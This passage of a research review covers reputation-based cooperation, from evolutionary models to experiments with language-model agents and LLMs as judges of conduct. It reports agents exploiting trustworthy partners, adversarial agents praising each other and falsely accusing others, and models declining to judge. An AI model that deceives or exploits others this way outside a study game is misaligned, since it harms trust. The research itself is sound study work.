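The stern-judging calculation suggests why this works. Suppose that each observer looks at two of an agent's actions and considers the agent bad only if both seem wrong. With independent opinions and vanishing errors, each action seems wrong with probability 2g(1 − g), so g must satisfy

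g = 1 − [2g(1 − g)]².

The only solution is g = 1. A population that starts at 50% moves to 75%, 86%, 94% and then 99%, although no one has exchanged opinions.

Waiting for two refusals before considering an agent bad requires twice as much information, and agents can take advantage of the second chance. In a population where everyone else is in good standing, an agent that refuses one request in six at random saves 1/6 per round. Only 1 in 36 observers sees two refusals and considers it bad, which lowers its payoff by 3/36, or 1/12. It therefore earns about 0.08 more per round than an agent that always helps. An agent that always refuses is still caught almost every time.

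### Artificial agents among people

Artificial agents could also bring people's opinions closer together. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models 100 people who judge one another privately and copy strategies that earn more. Each person sometimes meets an artificial agent instead of another person. The agent's strategy is fixed, and people cannot copy it. If there are several agents, they share all their opinions. In the main version of the model, people apply image scoring to the agent, whatever rule they use for each other, because earlier research found that people judge machines mainly by what they do. The people are simulated, so the results are predictions and not evidence about human behaviour.

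An agent that helped those it considered good and refused the rest increased cooperation under all four rules. Without it, people hardly cooperated under simple standing, stern judging or shunning. Cooperation was higher under image scoring but stayed below 65%. The effect depended on how often people interacted with such agents, not on how many agents there were. Under image scoring and simple standing, a small share of interactions with agents was enough to raise cooperation. Stern judging and shunning needed a larger share, at which point cooperation suddenly became nearly universal.

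The agent judges people from its own encounters with them, so it can tell constant refusers from helpers more easily than people can. It withholds help from the refusers, which makes refusing less profitable. People also see how others treat the agent, which widens the gap between the reputations they give to refusers and helpers.

Once the agent reliably identifies refusers, people no longer need to identify them. If everyone else always helps, a refuser earns b from people but nothing from the agent. The refuser does worse than a helper if the share of interactions with the agent exceeds c/b, or 1/3 in the running example. In the simulations, most people ended up helping unconditionally, while a minority still checked reputations. Such a population depends heavily on the agent's judgment. Pires and Santos assume that when the agent misjudges someone, all its copies make the same mistake,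 but they set its error rate at only 1%.

More cooperation did not always mean more agreement. With the agent present, disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, because without the agent, people using shunning had agreed in thinking badly of nearly everyone. When people judged the agent by the same rule they used for each other, stern judging still led to cooperation, but their opinions of one another remained as divided as before.

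The agent's effect on cooperation depends heavily on its strategy. An agent that always helped reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, because its help also benefited refusers. An agent that always refused also reduced cooperation in most cases. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) summarises similar results for public reputations, where a fixed negative view of artificial agents undermined their benefit and a fixed positive view could increase it.

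### Own experience and other people's reports

An agent must decide what to do when other agents' reports contradict its own experience. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, simulated this choice in populations of 100 agents with no shared assessment rule. Each agent keeps a score for every other agent, raising it when that agent helps and lowering it when that agent refuses. It also considers others' opinions of a partner, weighting each opinion by its relationship with the agent who holds it.

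Two kinds of cooperative agent use these reports differently. *Friend-focused* agents listen only to those that have treated them well. *Heider* agents also listen to their enemies, but draw the opposite conclusion, so they tend to help an enemy's enemy and refuse an enemy's friend. Both compete with agents that always refuse to help, and successful types spread.

Cavaliere and colleagues varied two probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that an agent helps when its own experience favours the partner but the reports do not. The second, q, is the chance that it helps when the reports favour the partner but its own experience does not.

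| Which information prevails | p | q | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' reports | 0.2 | 0.8 | Cycles of high cooperation, polarisation and invasion by refusers |
| Own experience | 0.8 | 0.2 | Few invasions, but little cooperation; Heider agents most common |
| Whichever is favourable | 0.8 | 0.8 | Stable, widespread cooperation among friend-focused agents |

When reports prevail, Heider agents first do well because they form connections quickly. They then split into two camps that cooperate internally but refuse each other, much as in the stern-judging example. Agreement within a camp does not protect it, since an agent that always refuses can pass for a friend because it is an enemy's enemy. These refusers then take over, the network breaks up, and friend-focused agents eventually rebuild it.

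Agents that rely on their own experience prevent most of these invasions, but they miss many partners who would have cooperated. Results were best when agents helped if either source was favourable and took reports only from friends. Friend-focused agents dominated when p was above about 0.4 and q above about 0.5. Listening only to friends limits the damage from bad advice because agents ignore the opinions of those who haven't helped them. Reports in the simulations contained no noise or deliberate lies, so the polarisation arose entirely from how agents used honest information.

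## Experiments with AI agents that can see or share records

In the donation game, a language model receives the rules and whatever is known about the other player as text, and it answers with a choice. It has no built-in strategy for the game, so only experiments can show whether it rewards a good record or tries to earn one.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind. Their agents played the donation game over several generations, and the most successful agents of each generation passed their strategies on to the next. A donor could see what its recipient had done in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had done before that, and so on. Each population consisted of copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than GPT-4o agents.

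Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that, unlike in an open network, the agents in this experiment got their information about others from a central source and played a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, nobody can gain from a good reputation, so a self-interested agent refuses to help. A good reputation then has no value in the round before either, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Agents that kept helping were therefore not maximising their own payoffs.

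### Four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three other arrangements in games without a known end. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. They omitted the games' names and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to keep the models from simply recalling a textbook answer.

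One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game (b = 2, c = 1) plus one point for each player. The others were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides how much to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price.

In a single round with no added mechanism, nearly all the models almost never cooperated. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in every game except the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms.

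- **Repetition.** Agents played the same partners again and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents met randomly chosen partners each round and saw a record of each partner's last three rounds. An extended version of the record also listed what those earlier partners had done in their own previous encounters, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Agents could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to refuse on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.
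- **Contracts.** Agents could sign an agreement to pay each other depending on what they did. In this prisoner's dilemma, if each agent owes the other 2 points whenever the other cooperates, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the repetition and reputation conditions, they played 15 rounds and were told that after each round there was an 80% chance of another. To match this, the reported averages give each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before.

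The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone refused and 100% means everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, this percentage is also the weighted share of decisions in which agents cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
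| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates drastically when partners vary. They compared repetition, in which agents keep the same partner, with reputation, in which partners change but agents see records. Records therefore did not make up for the loss of a fixed partner. The experiment had no condition in which partners changed and agents saw no records, so it does not show how much the records contributed to cooperation.

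Mediation and contracts worked best, but mediation needs someone to act for the agents that delegate, and contracts need someone to enforce the payments. An open network may have no one who can do this, whereas a record only has to be visible.

### Evolutionary pressure

People who deploy agents may switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those with higher payoffs. The models themselves did not change. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff had risen from 59% to 99% under repetition, and to about 100% under mediation and contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%, as more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared.

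This encouraging result does not cover reputation, because the calculation requires a table of every model's payoff against every other. Such a table cannot sensibly be built when each agent's result depends on a changing series of partners and their records. The model rankings also give no reason to assume that reputation would follow the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under repetition but the least under both versions of reputation, where Qwen3-30B earned the most.

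### How the models used the records

The models did respond to bad records, refusing 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had refused in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Timing may explain part of this gap. All agents start together, so the only partners without a history are those in the first round. By later rounds, an agent has often met or read about agents that refused to cooperate, and may have become less willing to cooperate with anyone. The gap could therefore reflect a general decline in cooperation rather than distrust of agents with good records. Comparing newcomers with established agents in the same round would separate the two explanations.

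Tewolde and colleagues suggest several reasons why reputation lagged. Agents may expect to get away with free-riding when their partners keep changing, and a few agents that refuse to cooperate can undermine cooperation for everyone. When two agents have a dispute, all the others must also judge correctly who was at fault. GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning and found concern about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation. The models occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason for decisions under repetition, but not under reputation.

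Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. The comparison is loose because that experiment tested generalised reciprocity.

### Whether the form of the record was to blame

CoopEval's records list actions and payoffs, with one encounter nested inside another. In the published example, Agent 10's entry includes its match with Agent 9, with Agent 9's previous match nested under that. The records don't label any agent as good or bad, so agents may still disagree about who deserves help.

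To apply a standing rule, a model would have to work back through these nested entries and decide whether each refusal was justified. Tewolde and colleagues prove that extended records can sustain full cooperation with such a rule, but only if the record goes back to the beginning. With the three rounds used in the experiment, they prove only that cooperation is an equilibrium in a weaker sense, which allows threats that agents would not want to carry out.

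The benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma may also be too small for records to sustain it. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a record of both parties' actions supports cooperation in the donation game only if b is greater than 2c, and here b is exactly 2c. That model describes very large populations, so it is only a rough guide to a small experiment, but a game with a larger benefit would be a fairer test of records.

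Randomness also made the records harder to interpret. Agents could choose probabilities instead of a definite action, and the record showed only the resulting action. An agent that chose to cooperate with 90% probability would sometimes be recorded as refusing, just as it would if its help had failed by accident.

The results partly support the idea that simpler records work better because long or complicated ones confuse the models. The simple record led to more cooperation than the extended one in all four games, and in the prisoner's dilemma a two-round record worked better than a three-round one. But the difference between the simple and extended records was clear only in the trust and public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of record length and continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma, and the extended record did better in two of them.

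Another result seems to contradict the theory that a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With the simple record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% when the chance of another round was 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. The weighting of rounds could produce this pattern. The first three rounds account for about two thirds of the average at 0.7, but a third or less at 0.9. If cooperation declines as refusals accumulate, the average will be higher at 0.7 even if the agents behave identically. Under repetition, where cooperation was more robust, the chance of another round made little difference.

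Results from a control game suggest that the format of the records was not the only problem. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates too, so agents gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. Full cooperation gives 5 points. With the same kinds of record, agents averaged 4.96 points with the simple version and 4.89 with the extended one, compared with 4.79 under repetition and 3.67 with no mechanism. The models could therefore coordinate with these records present when nobody gained by cheating. Rerunning the prisoner's dilemma with each agent's standing printed beside its name would be more informative. Tewolde and colleagues leave records with explicit social norms to future work.

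### Agents that choose whom to meet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their system, RepuNet, has 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, the agents write short assessments of one another and give each other scores from −1 to 1. An agent can pass its opinion on to a listener of its choice, who judges whether the gossip is credible. Each agent then decides whether to keep the other as a potential partner. There is no public record, so agents rely on their own assessments and gossip.

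The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both refused. If only one refused, it earned 5 and its partner earned nothing. They also took part in two less abstract scenarios. In one, residents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the other, investors gave money to trustees who could break their promise to share the returns. Agents in the control group kept their memories and network of contacts but did not assess or gossip about each other.

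The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| With gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut their links to agents that refused to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates were 95% with both Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10% and 25% in the control groups.

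Half of the agents in the prisoner's dilemma were prompted to be altruistic and cooperative, and the other half to put their own benefit first. This mix alone did not produce cooperation. The control group's cooperation rate ended at 9%, so nearly all the altruists had stopped cooperating too. With the full system, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least about 86% of the time, assuming that both kinds played equally often. However, the altruists gave them reliable partners from the start, which a purely self-interested population would lack.

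Removing gossip lowered cooperation surprisingly little, by at most four percentage points, so agents could do almost as well with opinions based only on their own encounters. An agent that remembers who cheated it and stays with those who did not is using direct reciprocity, even if the memory is labeled a reputation in the software. Every version of the experiment also let agents choose their contacts, so the results do not show whether reputations would have worked as well with random pairing, as in CoopEval.

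In the energy scenario, about 90% of the agents' gossip was positive, whereas people tend to talk more about bad behaviour. Gossip that rarely mentions refusers gives others little warning about them, which may be partly why removing gossip had so little effect.

### Public gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues ruled out direct reciprocity by using a donation game in which no two agents meet twice, so agents can't base decisions about a partner on their own experience with it. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient posts a message about the donor after each encounter, using one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. Everyone can read the log of these messages, which makes it a public record, but participants write the entries and include opinions as well as facts.

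The experiment tested four chat models, which answer directly, and four models classed as reasoning models, with five runs per model. Every agent's prompt told it to pursue its own long-term payoff in a game with no end, where each round's payoffs were worth 0.99 times as much as the previous round's. The control agents decided in the same way but could not gossip.

| Model | Type | Help without gossip | Help with gossip |
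|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model and had a far larger effect than the records in CoopEval. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models respond to incentives. These models never helped without gossip, and they mostly refused even with gossip when the game had a known last round, while some chat models went on helping. They also helped more when future payoffs counted for more. But when gossip could support cooperation, reasoning models helped no more often than the chat models, averaging 85% of cases compared with 87%.

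Reasoning models usually criticised donors that refused, whereas chat models mainly described the refusal neutrally. To see whether the wording mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models did worse than with written gossip. In theoretical models, a binary label is enough because every agent already knows how to respond to it. A language model needs some indication of what the label implies, which a sentence of praise or criticism provides.

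The system also held up fairly well against hostile newcomers. When one agent always refused and never posted, the others helped it less and less as it had more encounters. In another test, two agents always refused, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two. The regular agents compared accusations with their own experience and discounted those that did not match it.

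### Choices that others will see

The experiments above mix two effects of reputation. An agent can treat others according to their records and can behave better because its own record is at stake. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately with five small open models. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with the same payoffs as in RepuNet. The prompt included the stranger's score, between −5 and 5, and a short history that matched it. The prompt described the agent's choice as recorded and visible to future opponents in half the trials, and as anonymous in the other half.

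| | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-score strangers compared with low-score ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice is public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation when no score is shown | 60% | 20% |

Both groups responded much more to the other player's score than to whether others would see their choice. This is a problem for indirect reciprocity, which works only if agents also change their behaviour to protect their own standing. When nobody would find out, the reasoning models sometimes refused a stranger with a score of 5 more often than one with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners.

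The small effect of being seen may be due more to the setup than to the models. The future opponents existed only in the prompt, and the game ended after one round, so an agent could not experience the consequences of a bad reputation. The two models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and two are too few to represent all instruction-tuned models. The experiment does show that language models can tell strangers apart by a single number, at least when it comes with a few past actions that explain it.

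### Prompted and trained agents

All these experiments used the models as released and did not update their weights during the games. Lin and colleagues did train an agent on its own payoffs, and it learned to respond to reputations, but the rest of its population followed fixed rules. Their result does not show whether a group of learning agents would together develop rules for responding to reputations.

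### Why the results differ

Reputation reportedly raised cooperation by a few percentage points in some experiments and led to nearly complete cooperation in others. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain this variation.

| Study | Agents | What an agent sees | Decisions per agent | Cooperation without and with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | At least 10 | List of partner's recent actions | 15 | 10%; 36–41% |
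| Ren and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 20 | Own assessments and gossip | Until cooperation settled | 9%; 93% |
| Zhu and colleagues, donation game | At least 9 | Own experience and a public log of opinions | About 4 as donor | 0–36%; 60–100% |
| Jung and colleagues, single rounds | 2 | Partner's score and short history | 1 per trial | 4–12 points higher when public |

A plausible cause of the gap between CoopEval and ALIGN is the form of the information agents receive. Instructions to be selfish do not explain the gap, because both papers told agents to pursue their own payoffs. In ALIGN, the recipient judges the donor's action and everyone reads that judgment, whereas in CoopEval each agent has to judge the raw actions itself. Zhu and colleagues' test with digits supports this explanation, since cooperation fell when the messages lost their meaning and everything else stayed the same.

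The mix of models probably matters too. The ALIGN and RepuNet populations each ran on a single model, so their agents probably interpreted the same message or refusal in the same way. CoopEval combined six models that behave differently. Disagreement between observers undermines reputation under private assessment, and copies of one model disagree less. An open network would look more like CoopEval's mixed population.

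Jung and colleagues tested whether altruistic agents make others more cooperative, using groups of five agents who played each other anonymously for ten rounds at a time. When two agents were told to keep cooperating whatever happened, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models did not benefit, and did slightly worse on the pooled measure. RepuNet's high cooperation rate may therefore depend on both its altruists and the other agents' ability to seek them out.

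A single sentence in the prompt can also affect how far ahead a model looks. In games of 30 rounds, Jung and colleagues reminded agents that the best move in one round might not lead to the highest total score. This reminder increased the difference between a reasoning model's cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 percentage points, but it did not help an instruction-tuned model. Experiments that describe the future differently to agents may therefore get different results even when the payoffs are identical.

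### Small populations and short games

The theory concerns populations of thousands, but the largest of these experiments, RepuNet, has only 20 agents. At that size, agents could in theory sustain cooperation without any shared reputation. With RepuNet's payoffs and random pairing, they can do so by refusing anyone who has cheated them, provided δ is at least 0.95, meaning that they expect to play about 20 rounds. The required δ is even lower in RepuNet itself, because agents can also choose to meet the same partners again.

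CoopEval is a harder test despite its smaller population, because its agents expect the game to end sooner. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the dilution condition allows cooperation based on each agent's own experience in groups of up to five. The published example includes agents numbered up to 10, so they would need either shared records or contagious punishment to cooperate. In ALIGN, partners never meet again, which reproduces the most important feature of a large population. But its scores imply that each agent made only about four decisions as donor, although the prompt described the game as endless.

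Such short games can miss the slow failures that theory predicts. In Uchida and Sasaki's simulation of stern judging, opinions were completely disordered after each agent had acted as donor about 50 times. A population that still cooperates after four decisions could be at the start of the same decline. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and results differed so much between models that they may not hold for later ones.

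A larger population would also change the record. If 10,000 agents met in pairs and each pair posted one message, the log would grow by 5,000 messages per round. Agents could not read the whole log before each decision, so each would have to search for entries about its partner or rely on a summary. Entries about the partner alone would not show whether the agents it refused to help had deserved it, and a summary would reflect the judgment of whoever wrote it.

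## How language models judge the conduct of others

A reputation system needs an assessor to judge agents' actions. Among AI agents, the assessor will often be a language model too, whether it summarises a shared log or advises a single agent. Developers do not build their models around a particular assessment rule, so researchers have to infer the rule from a model's judgements.

### Extracting a rule

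To find the rule a model uses to judge donors, researchers describe a recipient's standing and a donor's action, ask the model what it now thinks of the donor, and repeat this with many variations. Under second-order information there are four cases, because the recipient is good or bad and the donor helps or refuses. The share of "good" verdicts in each case gives one probability, and the four probabilities together describe the rule.

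*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 models judge people's decisions about whether to help others. A typical prompt states that the model knows Alice and Omar, that it thought badly of Omar when it last saw him, and that Alice now decides not to help him. The model must call Alice "good" or "bad". Combining five wordings, 16 names and nine contexts produced 43,200 prompts. Some of the contexts spelled out the costs and benefits of helping.

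The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from their answers. A probability of 69% therefore means that the model approved in 69% of the situations, not that it had a 69% chance of approving in each one.

The table shows how often eight of the models approved of the donor.

| Model | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
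|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Apart from Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everything, the models agreed on how to judge conduct towards good recipients but disagreed when the recipient was bad. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image scoring, while GPT-4o was nearer to simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B resembled stern judging.

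Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left out these answers, so each model's figures cover only the cases it judged.

Details that should be irrelevant also affected the verdicts. Averaged over all models, changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted approval by up to almost 10%. The context in the prompt had a larger effect. The models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt included a concrete need and the costs and benefits than when the request was vague.

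### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then test each rule in a model population of 100 people who play the donation game and adopt the language model's verdicts. Each person always helps, always refuses, or helps only recipients they consider good. People tend to copy strategies that earn more. Intended help fails 1% of the time, and observers misremember 1% of verdicts. The cooperation index is the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps.

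With public reputations and b = 5c, the index was about 0.96 for stern judging, 0.75 for simple standing, 0.51 for image scoring and 0.24 for shunning. Most of the language models' rules fell between image scoring and simple standing, and so gave an index between 0.5 and 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B did best. GPT-4o did poorly for a model so close to simple standing, which Pires and colleagues attribute to it sometimes approving of donors who refuse good recipients.

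More surprisingly, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 also produced high cooperation, although their judgments of donors who meet bad recipients follow no recognisable rule. The incentive condition for public records may explain why. Helping a recipient benefits a donor if it raises the donor's chance of approval by more than c/b, which is 20 percentage points here. Under GPT-4o's rule, helping a bad recipient raises that chance by 31 points, so donors do better to help refusers too. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments, it lowers the chance by 8 points, so donors can refuse without hurting their reputation. Under Grok 2's, it raises the chance by 22 points, just above the threshold.

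By this calculation, only three of the 21 rules, those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, give donors a reason both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. At b = 3c, the threshold rises to 33 points, and the rules of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2 also meet both conditions.

The ranking changed when reputations were private. Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge under public reputations, produced almost no cooperation, and most other rules did little better. Only rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, sustained moderate cooperation. All observers still consulted the same language model, but each gave it their own earlier opinion of the recipient. According to Pires and colleagues, cooperation collapsed because discriminating donors disagreed about whom to help and whom to punish.

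The extracted probabilities show how much this disagreement matters when nearly everyone refuses to help. Under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, about 46% of opinions about these refusers are still good, because refusing a bad recipient usually earns approval. When a discriminating donor helps someone it likes, more than half of the observers dislike that recipient, and they approve of the help only 27% of the time. The donor gives something up and gains little standing. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, observers who dislike the recipient still approve of the help 96% of the time.

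If reputations are public, discriminating donors must make up about a fifth of the population to earn more than refusers at b = 5c under either rule. If reputations are private, they must make up about a quarter under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule but more than 80% under Llama 3.3 70B's, so a population that has fallen into refusal can recover much more easily under Haiku's rule. Rules close to simple standing also remain vulnerable to constant helpers.

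These results concern simulated people who accept every verdict. The study did not test how far real people or AI agents would follow a model's opinion of someone else.

### Changing the verdict with a prompt

Pires and colleagues tried to change the rules of four models by adding a single instruction to the prompt. The instruction asked the model to do one of the following:

- imagine everyone judging as it does (*universalisation*);
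- imagine itself in the donor's place (*empathising*);
- consider whether its verdict rewards cooperation and discourages refusal (*signalling*);
- remember that its verdict may influence others and that the goal is to maximise cooperation (*motivation*).

The last instruction, to maximise cooperation, moved all four models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, while its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. Helping a bad recipient would therefore raise a donor's chance of approval by 43 percentage points. By the incentive condition, this change would make the model's rule support less cooperation when reputations are public, though it should support more when they are private.

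Signalling made the models stricter towards donors who refused bad recipients, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of such refusals fell to 30%. The effects of the other two instructions varied by model. Empathising raised Phi-4's approval of refusing bad recipients from 53% to 84%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping good recipients from 85% to 42%. Under universalisation, Llama 3.1 8B rated almost every donor as bad. None of Qwen 2.5 7B's probabilities moved by more than seven points.

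None of the four instructions stated an assessment rule outright. An operator who wants stern judging could write that rule into the prompt, but the experiment does not show how reliably a model would apply it.

### Judging members of a group

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for stable rules to groups whose members contribute to a common project. In the game it studies, each member can pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied and shared equally. With three members and a multiplier of 2, each earns 1 if all contribute. If one withholds, it earns 1.33 and the other two earn 0.33 each.

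Reputations are public. In the three-player game, a rule judges a player by its action, its own standing and the number of good partners, which gives 12 cases. A strategy has to cover six situations. Wei and colleagues checked all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, with each type of error occurring 2% of the time. At a multiplier of 2, they found 656 cooperative combinations that were evolutionarily stable. At 1.1, where contributing pays less, only 128 remained. The 128 rules agree on five cases:

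- A player, whether good or bad, earns a good reputation by contributing when both partners are good.
- A player, whether good or bad, earns a bad reputation by withholding when both partners are good.
- A good player earns a good reputation by withholding when exactly one partner is bad.

The other seven cases can be judged either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules, each with one stable cooperative strategy. Wei and colleagues summarise them as "all good, help; one bad, halt". In four-player games, 2,048 combinations follow the same principle. Wei and colleagues call the principle necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but some of the 656 combinations do not follow it and are still stable when the multiplier is high. The principle identifies the combinations that maintain high cooperation and resist free riders even when contributing brings little return.

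A rare free rider nearly always appears alone. If 1% of players are bad, a player with two partners meets exactly one bad partner about 2% of the time and two bad partners only 0.01% of the time. A rule that reacted only to two bad partners would hardly ever punish anyone, so stopping cooperation because of one is less excessive than it may seem.

This strictness also affects good players. When a player is wrongly given a bad reputation, both partners withhold contributions, so a 1% rate of such errors reduces the payoff from full cooperation by about 2%. A 1% rate of failed contributions reduces it by about 3%, because the original contribution is lost as well. The loss should grow in larger groups, which are less likely to contain only good players, though Wei and colleagues tested only groups of three and four.

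Twelve of the 128 combinations also have a tipping point. These combinations make it hard for bad players to recover when good players are rare, so a population that starts with too few good reputations ends up with almost none. In the combinations examined, this happened only when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations far more often than good ones.

Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in the three-player game, 50 times for each case. When given only a description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring. Two other prompts added background, one summarising the principles of the leading eight and the other explaining that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding could sometimes be justified.

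Both additions made the models more likely to approve of withholding, mainly when both partners were bad. When exactly one was bad, the models approved in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. They reached this conclusion by comparing the models' verdicts with the stable rules, and did not simulate a population that used those verdicts.

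The wording of the prompts may explain some of the leniency. The prompts labeled the actions neutrally as X and Y, but described X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden", which invites approval. The leading-eight prompt also described only pairs, where withholding punishes only the bad recipient. In a mixed group, withholding also hurts a good partner, and the prompt did not explain why that was acceptable. The test therefore shows only that the two models did not work out the group rule from these hints. They might still follow the rule if the prompt stated it.

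### Many agents, one judge

Thousands of agents that used the same model as judge would apply the same rule but could still disagree. In the private case of Pires and colleagues' study, one model judges for everyone, and cooperation still collapses under most rules. To reach the same verdict, agents must also give the model the same account of what happened and of the recipient's standing. A shared judge is close to a public reputation system if it reads a shared record, and closer to private assessment if agents each consult it about their own memories.

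Observers may still agree more often than the study assumes. Its evolutionary model applies each probability separately to each observer, whereas a language model at temperature zero will usually give the same verdict on the same text. Observers who relied on the same language model would therefore have fewer disagreements, but they would also share its mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using several as judges helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)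 reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

A panel of judges is less reliable when its members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong about 2% of the time. It was wrong 6.7% of the time, compared with an average of 8% for a single judge. A board of observers who all consult leading models would therefore correct far fewer mistakes than in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent members.

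Adding weaker open-weight models brought in more independent information, because their errors overlapped less with those of the leading models. But the mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%, than the three leading models together.

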